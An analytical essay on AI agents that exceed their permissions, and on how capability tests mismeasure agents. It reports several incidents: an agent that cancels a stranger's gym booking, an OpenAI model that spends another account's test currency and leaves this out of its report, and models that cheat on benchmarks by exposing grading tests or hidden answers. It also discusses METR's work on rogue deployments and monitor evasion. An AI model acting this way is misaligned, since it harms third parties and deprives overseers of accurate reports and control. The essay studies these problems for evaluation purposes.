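Bird's own post says only that the agent *could* cancel other members' reservations, not that it did. The account of the removal comes from a later report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, which dates the incident to April 30, 2026, says only that the removal "reportedly" happened. The messages that the ABC quotes are specific, so its version is probably right. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals and cyber security agency, repeats the story in a public warning, but it also relies on the ABC.

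In the last case, from June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. The model was allowed to publish small programs, called contracts, on Sepolia, a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Publishing them costs a fee in test currency, and the model had none. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that it first tried to get some from faucets, which are services that give it away. When that failed, the model looked for accounts with publicly known recovery phrases, which work like passwords. It checked 362 addresses before choosing one with enough test currency, according to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026).

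Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes a question from the model's reasoning log: "But using public known key/funds ethically?" The model decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia currency was "valueless", then spent the funds. According to The Block, OpenAI concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm when it needs the owner's consent.

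Neither of the model's reasons is very good. The currency was useful even if nobody would buy it, because the model was stuck without it. A public recovery phrase lets anyone take the currency, but it doesn't show that the owner has given it up. A better defence is that developers share these phrases for testing, so anyone who leaves test currency in such an account can hardly expect to keep it. The owner might well not have minded, but the model didn't know who the owner was and so couldn't find out.

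### Who learned about the step, and when

Disclosing an overreach doesn't make it permitted, but people can only correct a step if they know about it. Bird learned about the removal straight away, which was too late for the member who lost the place but early enough to stop the agent from doing it again. The agent told only Bird, though, and he writes that he had to tell it to draft the email reporting the flaw to the software company. Steinberger learned about the upload because he was curious enough to ask.

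The Sepolia model reported that it had finished its task but left out where the money came from. It spent the money on June 26, and OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on September 25. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* says the agent hid the act, while OpenAI says it "did not disclose" the account. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the omission was deliberate. Any summary leaves out most of what happened, and a model that considered the currency worthless might not have thought its source worth mentioning. But the model had considered whether the payment was ethical, so it had at least noticed that someone might object. Whether or not the omission was deliberate, anyone who read only the final report had no reason to look further.

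### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's catalogue scores overreach and deception on separate scales. One example of overreach in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is an agent using resources it was not meant to have. The report's examples of deception include lying to users and discouraging them from investigating a falsehood.

Of the catalogue's 44 incidents, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 of the 44, agents both overreached and acted deceptively. In five, they took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

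Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers those that resist an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Agents that get past routine security or monitoring fall in between. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier, based on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing (for overreach) or how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably (for deception).

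This system suits METR's purpose of finding out how close agents are to operating without human control, but it is less suited to measuring harm to other people. Removing someone from a badly protected waiting list takes little skill, so the gym case would presumably get a low score for overreach, even though a real person lost their place. Opus 4.7 does the scoring, which is slightly awkward because seven of the incidents involve that model.

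We can't infer from 25 of 44 incidents (about 57%) how often agents that overreach also deceive people. METR picked the 18 incidents from its own tests because they were interesting, and concealment makes an incident more interesting, which would push the share up. Successful concealment would push it down, because nobody can catalogue an incident they didn't notice.

The mix of models is no more informative. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the 24 public incidents, and 13 of those involved Mythos Preview. This may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. The catalogue also has only one incident from the Opus 4.6 system card, although the card describes both the GitHub and the Slack case. METR therefore either left one out or counted them together. It says it included only public incidents with enough detail.

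### Measured rates

METR, which had unusual access to the companies' internal models, reports that agents "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to complete them or to appear to. This finding is important, but "routinely" could mean one run in three or one in thirty. Working out the rate requires a count of all the runs, including the uneventful ones.

The count from a British test has the same limitation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cyber security evaluation in which some models went beyond the permitted scope. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving models from another laboratory. These counts alone don't show which laboratory's models had the higher rate, because the rates would be the same if the other laboratory's models had 8.5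 times as many runs.

The rate of overstepping also depends on which runs are counted. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and in 50 of them it gets stuck and finds something useful that it has no permission to use. If it goes ahead in ten of those cases, it oversteps in 1% of all its tasks but in 20% of those where it had the chance. A company can use the first figure to estimate how many incidents to expect if its tasks stay the same. The second is a better measure of the agent's conduct and a better guide to what would happen if the tasks got harder.

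*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports percentages, though from a simulation. The researchers used ToolSandbox, an environment in which an agent works with tools and a simulated user over many turns. They saved 1,036 moments at which the agent had to choose its next step, which could be to ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. They copied each moment once for every kind of step available. In each copy, they made the agent take that step, let it finish the task freely, and recorded whether it made an irreversible change without the required authorisation.

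| Kind of step the agent had to take | Runs with an unauthorised irreversible change |
|---|---|
| Ask the user | 4.3% |
| Search for information | 4.8% |
| Make a reversible change | 3.4% |
| Make an irreversible change | 3.7% |

The runs that began with a question were about as likely to go wrong as the others. The question didn't have to be about permission, and the same agent then continued the task, so asking a question doesn't by itself make an agent careful later. The agents were Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models, and an irreversible change was an option at only 218 of the moments. We therefore can't tell from the percentages how often a leading model oversteps on a real computer, and the differences between them are too small to mean much.

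### Does a goal include permission for ordinary means?

Hardly anyone thinks a user must approve every program an agent runs. A user who asks an agent how many customers are in a file has in effect agreed to let it use `wc`. People disagree about how far this implied permission extends.

In the comments on Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*, two anonymous readers disagree about whether Bird's agent had permission. One argues that it did exactly what he had told it to do. Nobody had told it to use only the sign-up form, or not to look for ways around it. The other replies that a request to get rid of an unwanted visitor doesn't include permission to shoot him. The first reader thinks an agent given a goal may do anything the user hasn't ruled out, while the second thinks it may do only what the user would expect.

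The security expert Bruce Schneier sees the case as an example of a genie, which grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he writes that he used to present such cases as hypotheticals in his talks. ASD calls much the same thing "specification gaming", a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended.

The comparison works well for the early bookings, because Bird wanted places in popular classes and the agent got them. It works less well for the waiting list, because Bird had asked whether it was *possible* to move him to the top, and a literal-minded genie would have answered yes or no. The agent went beyond both his words and his intentions. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just...* raises a similar objection about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,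 arguing that OpenAI's models violated both the letter and the spirit of their instructions.

Some Slashdot readers blamed Bird, and they are partly right. He could only move up a waiting list if someone ahead of him left it or moved down, so his question invited the agent to look for a way to get ahead of other people. But he didn't tell it to act on what it found, and he tried to reverse the removal as soon as he heard about it.

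A practical test is whether a competent human assistant would take the step without asking. Most would probably send a voice message to a transcription service. Few would log in as a colleague, and almost none would cancel a stranger's reservation. The test is weaker where agents and people differ. A human assistant can listen to a recording, so never has to decide whether to upload it, and nobody would go through 362 accounts by hand for a small amount of money. An action can therefore be ordinary for software even though people have never needed a rule about it.

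Asking who owned what the agent used settles more of the cases. Even if giving an agent a goal also gives it permission to use every ordinary means, users can only give permission that is theirs to give. Steinberger could let the agent use his key and the Slack user could let it use the Slack token, but Bird couldn't give away another member's place and OpenAI couldn't give its model a stranger's money. The argument about implied permission therefore matters for the first two cases and has little bearing on the others.

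A Slashdot reader argues that a programming interface defines what its callers have the right to do. By that reasoning, the gym in a sense allowed the cancellation because its system accepted it. But this treats anything technically possible as permitted, and a missing check is usually a mistake. The gym deserves criticism for its software, but the member who lost a place had no say in how it checked cancellations.

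### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks will sooner or later do something its user hates. Let *q* be the chance that the user would object to a step, *H* the harm if the agent takes it anyway, and *c* the cost of the interruption. Let *a* be the chance that the user reads the question properly before answering. A question is worth asking when

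$$aqH > c$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a user would object to a step, an unwanted step would take ten minutes to fix, and the user reads questions properly 90% of the time. Asking then saves 0.9 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.18 minutes on average, or about 11 seconds. If the question takes 20 seconds to read and answer, the agent should go ahead without asking.

Asking too many questions makes the important ones less useful. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the user would object to a riskier step, in which case taking it would do an hour of damage. If the user reads 90% of questions properly, asking first saves 10.8 minutes on average. If the agent has asked so many unnecessary questions that the user now reads only 20% of them properly, asking saves 2.4 minutes, less than a quarter as much.

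The formula also shows why it matters whether someone can undo a step. If undoing it takes two minutes, *H* is about two minutes, however bad the result would have been if left in place. But this works only if the user finds out, so an agent that acts without asking first should say so afterwards. Bird's agent promptly told him that it had cancelled a reservation, but it couldn't restore it. It would have done better to check whether it could before cancelling.

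Liu and colleagues trained a small model, SURE-Act, to make this kind of decision for an agent. It predicts three things about each available step: the chance *p* that the agent completes the task, the cost *c* of the interaction and the chance *r* of an unauthorised irreversible change. It then picks the step with the highest value of

$$p - \lambda c - \eta r$$

where λ and η set how much the last two count. The researchers compared 18 ways of choosing a step, and measured each against the best single kind of step for that set of tasks. On this scale, where completing a task is worth 1, always asking the user scored −0.165 and always making an irreversible change when possible scored −0.210. Always searching for information scored only −0.007. In this environment, an agent would do fairly well just by looking around before it did anything else. The researchers note that agents sometimes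 ask users for information that is already available in the environment.

SURE-Act had the best score, +0.009, but its lead was very small and the uncertainty range across task types included zero. It did somewhat better when it guided agents through whole tasks, raising the average score on unfamiliar tasks by 0.02 to 0.06. To get this gain, the researchers had to limit how often it stepped in. When it chose every step, the agent did worse than it had without help.

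Unauthorised irreversible changes became more common in every whole-task evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report them, so they describe their result as one about competence, not safety. Their choice of weights may partly explain the increase. In the comparison of the 18 methods, they set η to 1, so a one-point rise in the chance of success made up for a one-point rise in the chance of an unauthorised irreversible change. The member whom Bird's agent removed would be unlikely to accept that trade-off. Even after an experiment has measured how often such changes happen, someone has to decide how much they matter.

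Even without that problem, it's hard to know which step is best. When the researchers repeated the procedure three times, the best step changed at 345 (48%) of the 725 moments the repeats had in common. Small chance events in the rest of a task often mattered more than the choice between asking and acting.

Weighing the consequences in this way makes sense for the user's own things, but it works much less well for other people's. The Sepolia model estimated that *H* was close to zero and went ahead. It may have been right about the harm, but OpenAI objected because the decision belonged to the account holder, regardless of the model's estimate.

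### Rules that nobody wrote down

OpenAI's instructions for the Sepolia task may not have mentioned other people's accounts at all. In the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI writes that it "gave no permission to spend funds from an account the model found independently", which could equally describe a ban or instructions that never raised the subject. If they never raised it, it might seem unfair to expect the agent to follow a rule that no one had given it.

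In the worst cases, though, the agents knew the most important fact, which was that they were dealing with things that belonged to other people. Opus 4.6 knew that the GitHub token was someone else's. Bird's agent wrote that the booking system had no checks on cancelling "other people's reservations". The Sepolia model asked itself whether it was ethical to use the money. One general rule, that an agent shouldn't use other people's things without their consent, would have covered all three cases. Language models are trained on many statements of that rule, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what these agents did.

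The rule needs some interpretation because agents constantly use other people's property. They read websites and install free software, and the owners agreed to this by publishing them for that purpose. The Sepolia model treated a public recovery phrase as though it were similar. Reasonable people could briefly disagree about whether it was, which is a good reason to stop and ask. If the model had nobody to ask during training, it could have reported that it had run out of test currency.

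Local rules are a bigger problem, since an agent can't work them out from general knowledge. AISI's instructions in the July evaluation named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. A model that overstepped there might have misunderstood the exercise or ignored a limit it understood, and we can't tell which from the count of 19 events alone.

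The essay *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* points out that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already required a model to ask the user before taking an irreversible action. OpenAI's long-task model did not ask. The essay criticises OpenAI for leaving this requirement out of its public account of the incidents, and compares the omission to an engineering investigation that never mentions the safety standard that failed. The criticism seems fair, because adding a missing rule is a different task from getting a model to follow an existing one.

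Training on real incidents is one such remedy. OpenAI turned its long-task model's failures into new tests, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour once the model was in use. This suggests that a model can learn from examples what people allow, without a complete list of rules. After the Sepolia case, OpenAI also added safeguards to prevent live internet access in similar tasks, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets access anyway. Blocking the internet keeps a model out of strangers' accounts, but it doesn't make the model less likely to spend other people's money when it does have a connection.

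None of this helps an agent decide what to do with Steinberger's recording. There was no other owner to consider, and the agent had no general rule to follow. It would have needed to know whether he minded OpenAI receiving his voice messages, and it could have asked him on WhatsApp.

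## What do capability tests miss?

If someone had tested Steinberger's assistant on voice messages before his trip, the result would have depended on the computer as well as the model. The assistant could have passed on his laptop, which had ffmpeg, an OpenAI key and a network connection. The same model would have failed every time on a clean test machine with none of these. Both results would be correct measurements of the model and the computer together.

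### A score belongs to a whole setup

A test score depends on at least five things: the model *m*, the harness *h*, the tools *t*, the environment *e* and the budget *b* of time, tokens or money. Testers usually publish the score under the name of the model only. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, by improving the prompts, the tools, the harness and the budget. As long as the successes are genuine, a score is a lower bound on what more elicitation could achieve:

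$$S(m,h,t,e,b) \le \max_{h',\,t',\,b'} S(m,h',t',e,b')$$

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and its performance with the best possible harness. Nobody knows the latter, because nobody can try every harness. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at AISI, points out that a pass rate doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra bit of effort would gain.

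A single tool can make a large difference to a model's score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model scored 58.0% without tools and 78.3% with a simple image-cropping tool on questions about figures from biology papers. Human experts scored 77%, so the tool moved the model from far below expert level to slightly above it.

Time and memory limits also affect scores. When Gupta and colleagues removed them from Terminal-Bench-2, Opus 4.6's score rose from 73.9% to 83.1%. Across models, most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits.

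The evidence on harnesses is more mixed. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses (also called scaffolds) on questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best and worst harness. This figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures halves it to 14. The worst harness also had different web tools from the other two, so its design may not explain the whole difference. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only 6 points. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured harnesses than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness.

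Other comparisons found much less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding harnesses with METR's own general ones, resampling the results many times to see which came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5% of samples. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result. METR notes that companies build these products for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering further help when there was no user to answer. All of these harnesses run the same basic loop, which may be most of what a strong coding model needs.

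Agents with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the tokens used per solved task by up to a factor of 40. Under a tight token budget, a difference that large would also affect scores.

### More than one route to a result

Suppose an agent has three routes to a result, each of which works 40% of the time, and it can tell when a route has failed. If the routes are independent, all three fail in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases, so the chance that at least one works is

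$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^3 = 1 - 0.216 = 78.4\%$$

A test that offers only one of the routes would give a score of 40%. An agent that looks for alternatives on a real laptop can therefore do almost twice as well, even if it is no better at any single step.

Real routes are rarely independent, because they tend to share parts. Say all three need a network connection that works only half the time, and each route succeeds in 80% of cases when the connection works. Each still succeeds 40% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one does is now only

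$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.2^3) = 49.6\%$$

Routes can also fail together, since an agent that has misread the question will give the wrong answer by all of them. They compete for time, so an agent that spends 25 of its 30 minutes installing a program has little left to try another route. But dependence between routes can raise the combined rate above 78.4%, for example when one converter reads only the files that another can't.

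Repeated attempts at the same tasks show how much failures cluster. In Anthropic's results on WebArena, a set of tasks on websites, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.0% of single attempts. If its attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 99.7% of the time, but the actual figure was 74.0%. It failed all five times on most of the tasks that it failed at least once, presumably because something about the task or the setup caused the failures. Five tries at a task aren't the same as five different routes, but multiplying the routes' failure rates together will probably also overestimate the chance that at least one succeeds.

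### When a test withholds what agents have in use

A test that leaves out tools or features available in ordinary use gives an estimate that is too low. The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and it scores better if it needs fewer actions compared with people. In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark published two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are the results at three levels of reasoning effort:

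| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's headline scores are 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations instead of relying on those notes. Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

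OpenAI had investigated the same problem two months earlier, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra suggest a similar effect.

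The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and thinks a future general intelligence should manage with it. The adapter score is more useful for predicting what Astra will do in a product, because OpenAI uses both features in ChatGPT and Codex. Mixing the two is a common mistake. The technology site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over 7.8%.

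Neither harness let Astra run code. A third, called PRO-LONG, did, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game. According to ARC Prize, for a maze with guards Astra wrote a program to find a path, later ones to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. PRO-LONG included a sandbox for running code, so this isn't clearly improvised tool use. But a test without the sandbox could not have shown that Astra would build a small software library to win a game.

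Leaving out the forgotten keys that a real laptop may hold makes the estimate of overreach too low as well.

### When an agent takes a route the test did not intend

The opposite error is to count a success by an unintended route as evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, which makes the estimate of that skill too high. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warns that agent tests are especially open to this error because an agent that can run code has many ways to reach an answer. In the logs of its own tests, CAISI found agents that had come across solutions and others that had gamed the grading.

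Correcting for this can be harder than finding it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its simple harness. In one task it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

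| How METR counted runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, assumes Sol couldn't do the task honestly, though it may just have found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits Sol with programming work it didn't do. Dropping the runs with cheating avoids both problems but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

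METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that this didn't change its conclusions.

Runs in which an agent cheats are some of the most informative about improvised tool use. An agent that extracts hidden source code reveals little about its programming ability, but it does show that it can find and use something nobody offered it. Scoring the run simply as a failure therefore underestimates its ability to find unlisted ways to complete a task.

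Solving problems in unintended ways sometimes barely affects the score. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 hard questions that agents answer by searching the web. In March 2026, Anthropic ran an improved check on Opus 4.6's results and found 11 problems that the model had solved with help from leaked answers. For a multi-agent setup, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

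The rerun is good evidence that the leaks had not inflated the total by much. It is weaker evidence about the individual problems, because Anthropic reports only one new result for each, and a model that usually answers 87% of the questions correctly could miss three of 11 by chance. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic used that stricter method for its best single-agent setup, where the new check found three more cases.

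Leaks did more damage on SWE-Bench-Pro, a test in which agents repair software. The public version left later changes to each project in its history, including the correct repair, where an ordinary command could display them. Gupta and colleagues removed those later changes and ran the models again:

| Model | Public version | Later changes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% |
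| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% |

Opus 4.6 scores higher than Opus 4.5 on the public version and lower on the cleaned one. The leak therefore raised scores more for models that tend to look through a project's history. That is a sensible habit for a programmer, and it is also the kind of exploration that leads to unlisted tools.

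### When a test gives hints

A test can also give the agent information it wouldn't have in ordinary use, such as which program will work or where to look. The score then overestimates what the agent would find unprompted. In the door and division experiments, for instance, telling the largest Qwen3.5 model in one added sentence that a tool would work made it far more likely to try the tools.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect with the leaked repairs. When they told two Qwen models to inspect the project's history, the models scored 17 and 21 points higher than on the cleaned version. These gains reflect the leak and the instruction together, but they suggest how much a model can improve when someone tells it where to look.

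The line between a hint and good elicitation is not obvious. Gupta and colleagues also told Claude models to aim for 50 or more tool calls, because this got them to check things instead of only reasoning about them. The advice contains no information about the task, and any user could add it. A test of what a determined person could get out of a model should include such prompts, because leaving them out makes the estimate too low. But they inflate the result if the test is meant to show what an agent will do on someone's laptop after a short request. Testers should decide which of these they want to measure before they write the prompt.

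One test can contain several of these errors. A machine with few programs lowers the score, and a prompt that names the useful program raises it. These two errors may roughly cancel out, but the score will be wrong once the machine or the prompt changes.

### A test of improvised tool use

A test of improvised tool use should compare the same agent on the same task with different resources available. Suppose the agent receives a recording of someone reading a random six-digit number and has to write the number in a file. It can't have memorized the number or realistically guess it. The prompt is the same every time and doesn't mention transcription.

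| Version | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Direct tool present | A transcription tool on its list, and a shell |
| Direct tool absent | A shell, with no means of transcribing the recording |
| Direct tool absent, parts available | A shell, a program that converts audio and a speech program that needs the converted file |

Let *D*, *N* and *A* be the success rates in the three versions, from top to bottom. *A* − *N* is the gain from improvising with the parts, and

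$$\frac{A - N}{D - N}$$

is the share of the direct tool's benefit that the agent recovers without it. With *D* = 92%, *N* = 2% and *A* = 62%, the agent recovers 60 of 90 points, or two thirds. *N* should be close to zero. If it isn't, the agent has found a route that the designers missed, such as a copy of the answer on the disk, and they need to read the logs before they trust the other results.

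The version with parts should also contain a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to use. This could be a key to an online transcription service, in a file that identifies it as a colleague's private key. The key and the service would both be fake, so that nobody gets hurt. The permitted local program should work but take longer. Suppose two agents then do 100 runs each:

| Outcome | First agent | Second agent |
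|---|---|---|
| Completed within permission | 70 | 40 |
| Completed with the colleague's key | 0 | 30 |
| Not completed, key unused | 30 | 20 |
| Not completed, key tried | 0 | 10 |

Both agents complete 70% of the runs, so a completion score alone can't distinguish them. The second agent oversteps in 40% of its runs, including ten in which overstepping gained it nothing. METR already scores overreach separately from deception in its incident catalogue, and testers can score permission separately from completion in the same way. They should also leave the local program out of some runs, so that the colleague's key is the only way to get the number. In those runs, the agent should ask a question or report that it can't do the task, but a grader that checks only for the number would mark either response as a failure.

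Complete logs would show whether the agent saw the key and ignored it or never found it. CAISI has language models review its logs against a list of known kinds of cheating, and the models can separately flag unintended solutions. People then check the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reports. CAISI points out that such reviews can also catch broken tools and faulty tasks, which would otherwise look like a lack of skill. It also advises testers to set clear rules in the prompt and standardise what agents may use. That is good advice for comparing models, but a test of permission also needs some runs without explicit rules, because the worst documented cases involved rules that the agents could have worked out for themselves.

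The test needs many runs. If an agent uses the colleague's key in 2% of runs, there is only an 18% chance of seeing it happen in ten runs, and it takes 149 runs to raise that chance to 95%. The WebArena results suggest that repeating one task isn't enough, so the designers would also need other tasks of the same form, such as reading an unusual archive or extracting text from a scanned page. They should also use at least two harnesses, including one that people use at work, and repeat some runs with a larger budget to check that the agent isn't running out of time.

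### Can a finite test cover an open environment?

No finite test can cover an open environment. An agent with a shell and a network connection can install new software and use websites that didn't exist when the testers wrote their tasks, so it may fail every task and later succeed with a program published after the test. Failing a test therefore can't show that an agent has no way to do something.

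A test can still bound a specific risk. If an agent never uses the colleague's key in *n* independent runs, the true rate *p* is, with 95% confidence, below the value at which

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{or roughly } p = \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent never uses the key in 300 runs, its rate of use is probably below 1%, but only for the same setup and mix of tasks. A rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 uses in 100,000 tasks. Getting the bound down to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a single use, so repeating the test is a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

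METR investigated whether AI agents at four leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It combined results from benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges with private information about how the companies use and monitor their agents. In its progress report, METR concludes that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

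In one part of that work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR infers that current models, whose reasoning monitors can read, would find it very hard to do the same without being caught. This conclusion applies to many untested tricks without anyone having to predict them, because models would need to plan them in writing. It may not hold for long, because METR expects larger and more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

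Putting a key out of the agent's reach limits what the agent can do, regardless of which tasks the testers choose. That limit is only as reliable as the barrier around the key, and OpenAI's models have escaped from one test environment through a flaw that nobody knew about. But testers can attack a barrier directly, which is much less work than testing every task a user might think of.
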